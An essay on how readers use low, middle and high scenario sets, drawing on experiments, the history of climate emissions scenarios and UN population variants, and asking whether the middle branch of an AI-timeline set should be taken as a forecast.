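Researchers have seldom run experiments on readers of scenarios. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues searched the literature for *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014) and found only three such experiments on managers' judgement, all with students as subjects.

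Two of the three studies measured confidence, with opposite results. A reader who takes in the whole set of scenarios should become less sure of a single forecast, while one who adopts a branch may become more sure. According to Phadnis and colleagues' summary of both studies, Schoemaker (1993) had business students forecast quantities such as profit margin and market share, and they widened their forecast ranges after using scenarios. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead. Those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group. Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew more about what they were forecasting, so either difference could explain the opposite results.

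Phadnis and colleagues then tested working experts, including transport executives and government planners, in three workshops on American freight infrastructure. Each expert studied one scenario with a group, then heard how all the groups had judged the proposed investments. Nearly 70 percent of the judgements changed during the seaport workshop, but average confidence rose only from 0.811 to 0.814, on a scale where 1 is certainty, because some experts became more confident and others less.

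Experts who studied a single scenario tended to become more favourable towards investments that would be useful in it. When an investment was useful in the scenario the expert had studied, 63 percent of the judgements that changed at the seaport became more favourable, compared with 47 percent for all investments. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed their minds about half as often as the average. The time a reader spends on a scenario may therefore affect which one she favours as much as its position does, at least if she began without a firm view.

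Some experts became more willing to keep their options open after hearing about all the scenarios. In the workshop at a federal agency, the share of recommendations for the least flexible kind of investment, a commitment to specific projects, fell from 65 percent at the start to 50 percent at the end. This is some evidence against the fear that people who see several scenarios will plan for only one. However, half the recommendations were still inflexible, and the experts had a full day of guided discussion, which ordinary readers don't get. The workshops also had no control group, so the discussion itself may have caused part of the change.

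Giving people two scenarios can make their numerical forecasts worse. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, asked participants to forecast demand for products and decide how much to produce. Some saw only past demand, while others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. Those who read the scenarios made less accurate forecasts and worse production decisions. They appeared to concentrate on the optimistic scenario when the latest demand figure was above average and on the pessimistic one when it was below, rather than simply settling halfway between the two. A reader with only the 2029 and 2050 branches might likewise lean towards 2029 after an impressive new AI system and towards 2050 after a disappointing one.

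Seeing one extreme scenario can also change how people interpret the opposite one. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019), Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues asked people to forecast product demand and a stock index on the assumption that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Participants who had also seen the opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts, although it should have had no bearing on the scenario they were told to assume. Readers who see both the 2029 and 2050 branches may likewise interpret each as more extreme, which could make a branch between them seem the only sober one. However, the study did not measure how likely participants thought each scenario was.

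None of these experiments varied the number of scenarios to see which one readers adopted. Phadnis and colleagues used three scenarios in some workshops and four in others, but they chose the number to suit the size of the group. They also asked the experts which investments to make rather than which future they expected.

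## What happened to low, central and high sets in climate and population work

Climate scientists and demographers have published sets of scenarios for decades, and many of these sets run from low to high. Nobody varied one feature of the sets at a time, so the record can't isolate the effect of a scenario's position as an experiment could. But the work of government planners, researchers and journalists shows which scenarios they chose, and similar people might use an AI timeline set.

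### IS92a, one of six

In 1992 the IPCC published six scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions, named IS92a to IS92f. In the lowest, energy and industry emitted 4.6 billion tonnes of carbon a year by 2100, about a third less than in 1990. In the highest they emitted 35.8 billion tonnes, about six times the 1990 level, and IS92a lay between the two.

An IPCC review in 1994 advised researchers to use the full range of the six IS92 scenarios. It found no objective basis for saying how likely any of them was, and warned that IS92a's intermediate emissions did not make it the most likely. The IPCC noted in a later history of its scenarios that many researchers used IS92a alone and called it the "business-as-usual" scenario. IS92a's global population, economic growth and carbon dioxide emissions were moderate, but some of its regional assumptions were far from the middle of the published literature.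 A researcher who adopted it as a moderate scenario for one region could have been using an unusual one.

The IS92 set had six scenarios, so no single one was in the middle. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*, a 2007 review of how researchers had made and used such sets, calls IS92a "one of the central scenarios". Researchers may have avoided the extreme scenarios because of their position, but they needed another reason to choose IS92a over the other central ones.

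IS92a probably became the reference case through precedent. The IPCC had called Scenario A, one of four in its 1990 report, "business as usual". When the IS92 scenarios appeared, Mitchell and Gregory (1992), in *Climatic consequences of emissions and a comparison of IS92a and SA90*, calculated the warming that would follow from them and compared IS92a with the old Scenario A. Researchers therefore had grounds to treat IS92a as the new reference case from the start. Climate modellers then used it in comparisons for the IPCC's 1996 assessment, and anyone who wanted comparable results had to use it too.

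In mid-1998, the organisers of the US National Assessment, a study of how climate change would affect the United States, had to choose their climate projections. Only two climate models had runs that met most of their requirements, and the available runs of both used the middle scenario, IS92a. One model projected 2.6°C of global warming by 2100 and the other 4.2°C, so the assessment could show how much the models disagreed but not how much difference higher or lower emissions would make. The Climate Change Science Program considered this an unavoidable but serious limitation. The organisers had wanted more model runs, but they had no alternative to planning around a single middle scenario, and they never had to decide that it was the likeliest future.

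### Looking for a centre in the 2000 scenarios

The IPCC designed its next set to have no central case. It started from two uncertainties, whether people would put economic growth or the environment first and whether the world would become more integrated or more regional. Combining them gave four storylines, A1, A2, B1 and B2, listed alphabetically to avoid implying any order. The IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* explains that the writers chose an even number so that no storyline would look central or likelier than the rest. The IPCC wanted more than two storylines to show that the future depends on many forces, and thought more than four would be too complicated. The summary for policymakers also states that no scenario is the most likely, central or best guess.

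At a meeting in June 1998, climate modellers asked for three scenarios: one with central emissions, one with high emissions, and one in which greenhouse gas concentrations stabilised. The scenario writers considered either B2 or A1B, a version of A1, for the central case, at about 15 billion tonnes of carbon a year in 2100, and A2 for the high case, at about 30 billion. They instead gave the modellers one representative scenario from each of the four families, recommended using all four, and named none as central.

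The modellers' request is useful evidence because they made it before the final set existed. They wanted a middle scenario for their own work and were not responding to one already in the set. A central case gives modellers with limited computer time something to run first and gives research groups a common point of comparison. Users still have these needs when a set has no central case, so they may choose one themselves.

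At first, most modelling groups had the time and computer resources to run only the A2 and B2 scenarios, according to the IPCC's *Working Group I* report of 2001. Some people who worked on the scenarios expected researchers to rely on B2 as the median for emissions, although it had the least developed storyline. Its target population for 2100 encouraged this, since 10 billion fell between the 15 billion in A2 and the 7 billion in both A1 and B1. Participants had also suggested calling B2 "Muddling Through" or "Dynamics as Usual". The writers dropped all such names, but *Greenhouse Gas Emissions in a Dynamics-as-Usual Scenario* used the second one when it presented B2 to other researchers.

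A middle case soon returned when modellers for the IPCC's 2007 assessment concentrated on B1, A1B and A2, which gave them low, intermediate and high emissions. A US Geological Survey tool for projecting sea level along the Gulf of Mexico also presented three cases. Its output for Galveston, Texas, reproduced by the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, shows lines labelled "Low (B1)", "Middle (A1B)" and "High (A1FI)". A1B and A1FI belong to the same family and differ mainly in where the world gets its energy. A coastal planner using this tool saw three levels of one quantity, although the scenario writers had designed four different kinds of society.

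This is stronger evidence than IS92a that a middle scenario appeals to users, because SRES declined to label any scenario as central and removed the descriptive names. It doesn't prove that users thought A1B the most likely, since someone who can plot only three scenarios has good reason to pick a low, a middle and a high one to show the range.

The UK Climate Impacts Programme, which supplied British planners with climate projections, used four scenarios, labelled low, medium-low, medium-high and high. Its 1998 documentation suggested that the two medium scenarios could in one sense count as equally likely, while the outer two covered part of the tails. For the 2002 edition, the programme ran its most detailed regional model three times for medium-high and once for medium-low. It estimated the local detail of the other two scenarios from patterns in the medium-high runs. The even number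 kept any one scenario from becoming the obvious middle, but the two medium scenarios still received the most detailed modelling.

### Four pathways, ranked for modelling

In September 2007 more than 130 researchers and officials met in Noordwijkerhout, in the Netherlands, to plan another set of scenarios. They decided to start from radiative forcing, the warming influence that human activity adds to the atmosphere, measured in watts per square metre. The resulting "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs, are named after their forcing levels. In RCP8.5, forcing reaches about 8.5 watts by 2100 and is still rising. In RCP6 and RCP4.5 it levels off after 2100, and in the lowest pathway, later called RCP2.6, it peaks before 2100 and declines.

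These pathways were designed as an ordered set, unlike the storylines of 2000. The IPCC's meeting report, *Towards New Scenarios for Analysis of Emissions*, gives three reasons for having four of them. More than two would allow for intermediate pathways, a small number would limit the substantial resources needed to run climate models, and an even number "avoids the natural inclination to select the intermediate case" as the best estimate. The report cites no study of this inclination, though many of the participants would have known what happened to IS92a. It adds that none of the pathways is meant to be a best guess.

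Two pages later, the same report recommends that modelling groups without the resources to run all four pathways run at least the highest and lowest, then add RCP4.5, then RCP6. A group that could run only three would therefore have a low, a middle and a high pathway, which the choice of an even number was meant to prevent.

The plan changed before modellers began. Taylor, Stouffer and Meehl (2012) describe the experiments that climate modelling groups around the world agreed to run. The compulsory core included RCP8.5, which they call "high", and RCP4.5, which they call "midrange". RCP2.6 and RCP6 were optional. A group that ran only the core had no low pathway, and its "midrange" pathway was the lower of two.

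IPCC figures reproduced by MetLink (2020) give 42 models for RCP4.5, 39 for RCP8.5, 32 for RCP2.6 and 25 for RCP6, so at least seven models must have run RCP2.6 without RCP6. Groups were expected to complete the core first, so most of those models will have had exactly a low, a middle and a high pathway. Modellers left out RCP6, the pathway that made the number even, more often than any other, though the figures don't show how many groups set out to have three.

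Later users often had fewer pathways to choose from. The climate projection portal of NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, offers only RCP4.5 and RCP8.5. An official who relied on it had no middle pathway to pick and might have taken RCP4.5 as the optimistic case, regardless of where it ranked in the full set.

Even a user who considered all four pathways could treat one of the inner two as a best guess. CoastAdapt, an Australian guide for people planning for coastal climate change, suggests RCP8.5 for those who want to be cautious, or RCP6 "as the likely best guess" if international negotiations on emissions make progress. Because of that condition, the choice of RCP6 may not have depended on its position in the set. Still, having four pathways did not prevent the best-guess reading that participants at the Noordwijkerhout meeting wanted to rule out.

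### RCP8.5 as business as usual

The even-number rule was based on the assumption that people would look for a best estimate between the extremes, but many chose the highest scenario. By January 2020, treating RCP8.5 as business as usual was common enough that Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, a commentary in Nature, asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy.

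Two climate scientists replied quickly. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, linked the commentary to an earlier article in which Hausfather had argued that business as usual would probably lead to only about 3°C of warming. Mann contrasted this with the 3 to 5°C that people usually cite from IPCC projections, and objected that a newspaper column dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on the article. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual", as the latest IPCC report had already suggested, but called the change "just not very substantive".

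Part of the trouble is that "business as usual", like "baseline", can mean either a world without new climate policies or one in which present trends continue. These can differ widely when governments already have some policies and clean energy is getting cheaper.

RCP8.5 was also in the compulsory core of the modelling experiments, so data were plentiful, and its large changes made the effects of climate change easier to tell from natural variability. These reasons explain why so many studies used RCP8.5, but they don't explain well why people thought it likely. RCP4.5 was also in the core, and was run with slightly more models, yet it never became known as business as usual.

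Political motives can also draw attention away from the middle. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program predicted in 2007 that people who wanted strong action on emissions might emphasise the highest scenarios and their opponents the lowest. But opponents have used the highest ones too. When scientists retired RCP8.5 and its successor in 2026, President Trump wrote that the UN's climate committee had admitted that "its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG", as Hausfather and colleagues report. That would be a fair criticism of a forecast, but the researchers who developed the pathways had said in advance that these were not forecasts.

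### "Middle of the Road" and the newest set

After the RCPs, researchers developed five accounts of how societies might change, called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). The set of RCPs had an even number of members and so no single middle one, but the SSPs have SSP2, which is named "Middle of the Road". In its storyline, social, economic and technological trends stay close to historical patterns. The designers usually draw the SSPs on a grid that shows how hard it would be to cut emissions and to adapt to climate change, with SSP2 in the centre.

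SSP2 has become the usual starting point for research on cutting emissions. Most of the pathways that the IPCC assessed in its 2022 report on the subject used SSP2's assumptions about population and economic growth, or similar ones. A network of central banks and financial supervisors has also based its climate scenarios on SSP2. Researchers who want to compare two carbon taxes have to hold the rest of the world constant, and a moderate background is a sensible choice. But they learn much less about how the same taxes would work in the world SSP3 describes, where countries are hostile and grow slowly.

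SSP2's popularity, on its own, is only weak evidence that readers choose a scenario for its middle position. SSP2 is the central pathway, but it is also named "Middle of the Road" and its story continues present trends, and any one of these could lead a reader to choose it.

The newest set, which van Vuuren and other researchers published in 2026 for the IPCC's next assessment, leaves out emissions as high as those in RCP8.5. Hausfather and colleagues quote its designers as calling such levels "implausible", partly because of trends in the cost of renewable energy. The designers have made a limited judgement about likelihood, which their predecessors in 2000 refused to do. Ruling out the top of the range does not show which of the remaining pathways is most likely. However, the new pathways are named for their emissions, and one is simply called Medium, so readers who want a central case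 can now find it by name.

### The United Nations' three variants

Population projections are the closest parallel to a three-branch timeline set. About every two years, the United Nations' Population Division publishes *World Population Prospects*, which includes a low, a medium and a high variant for every country. Its demographers start with the number of people of each age and sex, and project forward using assumed rates of birth, death and migration. The medium variant uses their central assumptions for all three. The high and low variants differ from it only in fertility, which after a short transition is half a child per woman higher or lower.

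A difference of half a child per woman has a large effect on population over several generations. In the UN's 2017 revision, the medium variant gave a world population of 11.2 billion in 2100, the low variant 7.3 billion and the high variant 16.5 billion.

The United Nations presents the medium variant as its forecast. In 2017 it announced in a headline that world population was projected to reach 9.8 billion in 2050 and 11.2 billion in 2100, both figures from the medium variant. Journalists who wrote that the UN expected 11.2 billion people reported its view correctly. This is strong evidence that people cite the middle variant, but almost no evidence that its position in the middle misled them, because the UN had already told them which variant to use.

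For a long time the low and high variants had no probabilities, so a reader could not tell whether 16.5 billion was very unlikely or quite likely. The Population Division began to change this with its 2010 revision. Its demographers now simulate thousands of paths for each country's fertility and life expectancy, using past data from that country and others. The medium variant follows the middle of these paths, and all the paths together give a range with a stated probability. In 2017 the demographers estimated a 95 percent chance that world population in 2100 would be between 9.6 and 13.2 billion.

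That range is less than half as wide as the gap between the low and high variants. The low variant assumes that women in every country have half a child fewer than expected, starting at the same time and continuing for the rest of the century. In the simulations, fertility turns out lower than expected in some countries and higher in others, so the differences partly cancel. Research on probability judgements suggests that some readers would give each of the three variants a probability of one third, which would have been far too high for the outer two. A reader who adopted the medium variant and ignored the others would have been much closer to the demographers' own view.

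Probabilities have not replaced the single medium figure. The 2017 headline gave only medium figures, even though the demographers had already published their ranges. Yet probabilities can show changes that are barely visible in the medium variant. Between the 2022 and 2024 revisions, the medium figure for 2100 fell from about 10.4 billion to 10.2 billion, while the estimated chance that world population would peak before 2100 rose from about 50 percent to 80 percent. A government that followed only the medium variant would have seen a change of about 2 percent and could have missed how much more likely a peak had become.

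### Position, label and stated probability

The climate record partly supports the planners' warning, but it shows a broader habit than picking whichever scenario is in the middle. Users repeatedly asked for a central case, even before they had seen a set, and when a set had none they made one by dropping or relabelling scenarios. Much of this came from limited computing resources and the need for comparable results. Providing an even number of scenarios made the habit less convenient but did not end it.

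RCP8.5 is the only case in which the label and the middle position pointed to different scenarios, and readers followed the label. One case can't establish that readers usually do so, particularly since RCP8.5 was also the only pathway without climate policy. It does show that a set can badly mislead readers who ignore the middle scenario. Given the climate record, if the institute in the invented example called its 2050 branch "business as usual", it would have more reason to worry about that phrase than about the position of the 2035 branch.

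Stated probabilities appear only in the population record, where the middle variant was already the official forecast, so they could hardly have shown whether readers would give up a middle scenario that its authors had not endorsed. They did let readers check how much confidence the medium figure deserved and learn that the low and high variants were far less likely than their equal prominence suggested. The climate scenarios of 2000 offered no such check on B2 or A1B, because their authors had declined to attach probabilities to any scenario, a decision that other scientists sharply criticised.

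## When taking the middle date as the forecast is a mistake

Readers of the United Nations' population projections are right to take the middle variant as the forecast, but researchers who treated the IS92a emissions scenario that way went against the IPCC's advice. Taking 2035 as the forecast from a set with branches for 2029, 2035 and 2050 is therefore not automatically a mistake, and anyone who calls it one needs to explain why.

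Readers of the set take 2035 as the forecast, though that date may not be anyone's median. Even if it is, a median doesn't show how far apart the other possible dates are. This spread affects which plan is best, so a reader who remembers only 2035 may choose a bad plan.

The evidence that readers take 2035 as the forecast is indirect. It comes mainly from the compromise effect in shoppers and from how people use climate scenarios. The rest of the argument applies only to readers who do take the middle date as the forecast.

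### A middle date that is nobody's median

An author who wants to cover a wide range can choose an early date and a late one, then put a third between them without consulting any forecast. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord collects several real medians. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project then had a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as readily as a person does. Ord gives 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with people's, and the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The middle date in the invented set, 2035, falls in the middle of these medians but matches none of them. Averaging them wouldn't produce a meaningful median, because each is for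 a different milestone.

Some published medians are also conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert median of 2050 assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is then half of 80 percent, or 40 percent. The overall median would be around 2057, if the probability between the experts' 2050 and 2065 figures is spread evenly. These estimates are rough because they combine typical answers to two separate questions.

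Authors do not always settle what their own date means. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called their scenario a best guess. Seven months later, they added a note explaining that the scenario's year was not their median. In a 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, co-author Lifland still thought it was debatable whether the scenario's timing represented the median or the mode.

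The middle scenario can also contain the median without being the most likely one. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which Benjamin Todd updated in October 2026, describes a fast, a medium and a long scenario. Assuming no major pause in AI development, Todd very roughly gives 40 percent to the fast scenario, 30 percent to the medium one, in which transformative AI arrives before 2036, and 30 percent to everything else. The cumulative probability passes 50 percent in the medium scenario, so a reader who takes it as the forecast gets Todd's median but not the scenario he considers most likely. He says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next. A rise of just over 10 points for the fast scenario would move the median into it.

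Todd gives so much weight to the next few years because he doubts that the inputs to AI research can keep growing at their present rate much beyond 2030. The computing power available for training AI has recently grown three- to fivefold a year, but limits on making chips could slow that growth to about 50 percent a year from 2029. If AI has not begun to contribute to AI research by about 2028 to 2032, he expects the chance of reaching AGI in any given year to fall. An exaggerated version of this view would assign a 45 percent probability to the invented set's 2029 branch, 10 percent to 2035 and 45 percent to 2050. The median would still be 2035, even though it would be the least likely of the three dates.

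### The dates around a true median

Suppose instead that the institute gives 30 percent to 2029, 40 percent to 2035 and 30 percent to 2050. The cumulative probability rises from 30 to 70 percent at 2035, so 2035 is both the median and the most likely branch. A reader who takes 2035 as the forecast has picked the best single date by either measure, but still has a 60 percent chance of being wrong.

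Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 shows how much a median can leave out. The most likely year was 2028, but he gave AI only a 27 percent chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks almost everyone who heard this summed up as "4 years" would take it to mean between three and five. He would rather a policymaker understood that AI could arrive any time from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance that it falls outside that range.

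Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential terms, with a 28 percent chance that AI arrives in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later. He thinks it would clearly be a mistake to act as if AI will arrive in the next term just because that term is the most likely. A government that did so would have no protection if AI came sooner, and would waste the extra time if it came later.

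### The cost of being ready too early or too late

The spread matters only if it can change a decision. Suppose a ministry wants safeguards, such as trained inspectors and emergency procedures, in place when advanced AI arrives. Once ready, they cost £1 million a year to maintain until AI arrives. If AI arrives before they are ready, the ministry suffers a single loss of £L million. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume setup costs the same in any year and the ministry can't suspend the safeguards and restart them later.

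If the ministry is ready by 2029, it pays nothing when AI arrives in 2029, £6 million when AI arrives in 2035 and £21 million when AI arrives in 2050, for an average of 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 21 = £8.7 million. If it is ready by 2035, it loses L in the 2029 branch and pays for 15 unneeded years in the 2050 branch, for an average of 0.3L + £4.5 million. If it waits until 2050, it loses L in either earlier branch, for an average of 0.7L.

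| Safeguards ready by | AI in 2029 (30%) | AI in 2035 (40%) | AI in 2050 (30%) | Average cost, £ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 8.7 |
| 2035 | L | 0 | 15 | 0.3L + 4.5 |
| 2050 | L | L | 0 | 0.7L |

The 2035 plan is the cheapest of the three only when L is between 11.25 and 14. Above 14, its cost of 0.3L + 4.5 exceeds the 2029 plan's 8.7, and below 11.25 the 2050 plan is cheaper. If L is 12, the 2035 plan costs 8.1, the 2050 plan 8.4 and the 2029 plan 8.7. If L is 10, the 2035 plan costs 7.5, which is still less than the 2029 plan, but the 2050 plan costs only 7, so the ministry would do better to wait.

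If being unready would be a disaster, L is far above that narrow band. At an L of 100, the 2029 plan still costs 8.7 on average, while the 2035 plan costs 34.5. An official who is certain that AI will arrive in 2035 would choose the 2035 plan whether L is 10 or 1,000, because she expects the safeguards to be ready that year and the plan to cost nothing.

Two ministries can agree on the median and still need different plans. Suppose one believes the institute's probabilities, while the other is more sceptical and gives 10 percent to 2029, 60 percent to 2035 and 30 percent to 2050. Both have a median of 2035. If L is 30, the first ministry should be ready by 2029, at a cost of 8.7, compared with 13.5 for 2035. The sceptical ministry should be ready by 2035, at a cost of 7.5, compared with 9.9 for 2029.

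Whether it is cheaper to be ready by 2029 or by 2035 depends partly on p, the probability of the earliest branch. Being ready by 2029 adds six years of maintenance if AI doesn't arrive that year, and avoids a loss of L, measured in years of maintenance, if it does. The earlier plan is cheaper when L is more than 6(1 − p)/p, which is 14 when p is 30 percent and 54 when p is 10 percent. A reader who knows only the median can't calculate this threshold, because the median doesn't determine p.

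A single date can also lead people to give up on slow projects too soon. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time. A book therefore keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. Someone who treated Kokotajlo's 2030 date as certain would have abandoned every five-year project in 2026, even though his forecast gave a 37 percent chance that AI would not arrive before 2033.

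A plan for 2035 is also not necessarily a sensible halfway point between an early plan and a late one, because the world may differ in other ways by then. Ord suggests that by 2035 different companies may lead in AI, China may have overtaken the West in making chips, and high unemployment may have changed which regulations voters will support. Rules written for the companies that lead today could work well in 2028 and badly in 2035. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, therefore rejects both plans that need AI to arrive after 2027 and plans that fail, with no fallback, if AI arrives after 2027.

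The argument does not apply when the same action is best in every branch. If the ministry needs the inspectors anyway to deal with the AI systems companies already sell, it should hire them now, and wrongly expecting 2035 does not make that decision worse.

### Changing the outer branches

The institute could move its middle date without learning anything new about AI. If it replaced its branches for 2029, 2035 and 2050 with branches for 2027, 2029 and 2035, the middle date would move from 2035 to 2029, even if the stories for those two years stayed the same word for word. Readers who had dismissed 2029 as the extreme case would now find it in the middle.

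A forecaster who bases her probabilities on evidence about AI has no reason to change them just because a publisher swaps one branch for another. Unless the institute dropped 2050 because it had learned something, the new middle date is not evidence of when to expect AI.

The dates that people call early or late have changed a great deal, mostly in response to evidence. In 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, that even "long" timelines had become remarkably short (the Effective Altruism Forum reproduces the start of her essay as *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*). Before ChatGPT, she recalls, people with "short" timelines thought extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, and people with "long" ones saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30. In 2016, one writer used 8,500 words to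 defend a greater than 10 percent chance of advanced AI by 2036. Ord says many of those who argue for long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which used to count as short.

A "medium" branch between the two older positions might have been about 25 years ahead. In 2025, one between 5 and 20 years would have been 12 or 13 years ahead. A reader who remembers only that medium timelines are the moderate view could miss that they have shortened by more than a decade.

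A commenter on the forum objected that timelines had shortened mainly among people in technology circles. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". Whether or not the physicists are right, an institute that consulted them would choose later dates for its earliest and latest scenarios than one that consulted AI companies, and its middle date would probably be later too.

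### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Individual forecasters have repeatedly moved their dates, both later and earlier. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026), three researchers associated with the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025, and in 2026 two of them, Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved theirs earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead described their dates as only slightly earlier than before.

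Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development considerably. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters relied mainly on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their most aggressive model forecast from August, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance.

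This weakens the case for relying on a published spread, because experienced forecasters can make theirs too narrow. But it isn't a reason to prefer a single date, which would have become outdated just as quickly and left readers with no warning.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, before METR's estimate. The panel's superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had a median of 2047, close to the experts' 2050. If an author used 2027 and 2050 as outer branches and put a third halfway between them, it would fall in 2038, a date neither group had given. That happens to be Ord's median, but the author would not have used any of his reasoning.

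The two forecasts also concern different milestones. A superhuman AI researcher has to excel at only one kind of work, enough that an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The institute's AGI has to be commercially available and cover every mainly non-physical occupation. Both forecasts could be right if a superhuman researcher arrived in 2027 and AGI in this sense some years later. But the difference in milestones can't explain the whole gap, since the AI Futures Project also gives roughly even odds that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

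Recent evidence favours dates earlier than the panel's. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. While the survey was still open, METR reported a model that could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that over 18 months AI experts had underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it more.

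A reader could use this record to adjust the panel's dates, but it doesn't justify taking the midpoint between them and the AI Futures Project's dates, or treating 2027 as settled. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in that year as the baseline.

### Good reasons to use the middle date

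Someone who has to name one date, and for whom a year too early is as bad as a year too late, should name their median. With the institute's probabilities, a forecast of 2035 is off by an average of 0.3 × 6 + 0.3 × 15 = 6.3 years, compared with 8.7 for 2029 and 12.3 for 2050. The median minimizes this average, called the expected absolute error, for any set of probabilities. Moving away from the median brings the date closer to at most half of the probability and further from the rest.

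But being late is often worse than being early. If each year late is k times as bad as each year early, the best choice is the earliest date by which the forecaster gives AI at least a 1 in (1 + k) chance of having arrived. When k is 4, that chance is 20 percent, and the best date in the invented set is 2029.

An organisation's departments also need to share dates, but these don't have to be the middle ones. If a ministry trains inspectors for 2030 but orders their equipment for 2045, the inspectors will have nothing to work with. Any shared date would prevent this. With an L of 100, the ministry could tell every department to use 2029. It can also set different dates for unrelated projects. The podcaster Robert Wiblin reports that Ord wants governments to hedge against early AI while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years.

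A rule of always using the middle date at least stops officials from choosing whichever date suits them, which is how Ord expects many ministers to respond to uncertainty. He compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The rule offers less protection if the same officials commission the scenarios, because they can then get the middle date they want by choosing the outer ones.

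The middle branch deserves more trust when its authors built it around their own median and said so. A journalist can then fairly write that the institute's median date for AI that can do any computer-based job is 2035. If she writes that the institute predicts AI in 2035, her readers can't tell that its authors give 2029 a 30 percent chance.

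## AI scenario sets with a slow, a medium and a fast branch

AI scenario writers rarely say whether their middle scenario matches their own median forecast. Four published sets with slow, medium and fast branches leave this open. How other writers have cited them is a small, direct test of whether readers take the middle branch as the forecast anyway.

### Korinek's baseline

Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, offered economic policymakers three scenarios. In "traditional, business as usual", AI automates some mental work, but the workers it displaces move into new jobs that are more productive on average. In "baseline, AGI in 20 years", AI gradually becomes able to do all human work. In "aggressive, AGI in five years", the same thing happens faster. The article appeared in December 2023, so AGI would arrive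 around the end of 2043 in the baseline scenario and the end of 2028 in the aggressive one, while business as usual has no arrival date.

The two dates match the ends of a range that Korinek quotes from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who suggested in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. A reader who adopted 2043 as the moderate date would have picked the latest year in Hinton's range. That year looks moderate in Korinek's set only because the third scenario has no AGI.

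That third scenario assumes there is no limit to how complex a task people can learn, so workers can keep moving to harder jobs as machines take over the easier ones. The baseline and aggressive scenarios both assume that the brain has an upper limit, which AI may eventually reach, leaving no harder jobs to move to. They differ only in how soon AI gets there.

In the economic model that Korinek takes from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2023), wages rise at first in all three scenarios because labour is still scarce, but in the two AGI scenarios they then collapse as machines come close to replacing workers. A finance minister who plans only for the baseline is counting on years of taxable wages that the aggressive scenario doesn't include.

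Korinek estimated that each scenario had a more than 10 percent chance and gave no other figures. Chances of 15 percent for business as usual, 70 for the baseline and 15 for the aggressive scenario would fit that estimate. So would 40, 12 and 48, so the baseline could be the most likely scenario or the least. Korinek called it unwise to "formulate economic plans for a single scenario" and wanted policymakers to test their tax systems, safety nets and financial rules against all three.

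Korinek's labels work against this advice, because he calls the middle branch the baseline. He calls the slow branch business as usual, which also sounds like a forecast. If a reader took the baseline as Korinek's prediction, nobody could tell whether the label or its middle position was responsible.

A later article, AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, uses the fast branch instead of the middle one. It contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu's projection that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years with Korinek's scenarios, which "reach 18% annual GDP growth". The middle branch would not serve an article about how far economists disagree, which needs the most extreme figure.

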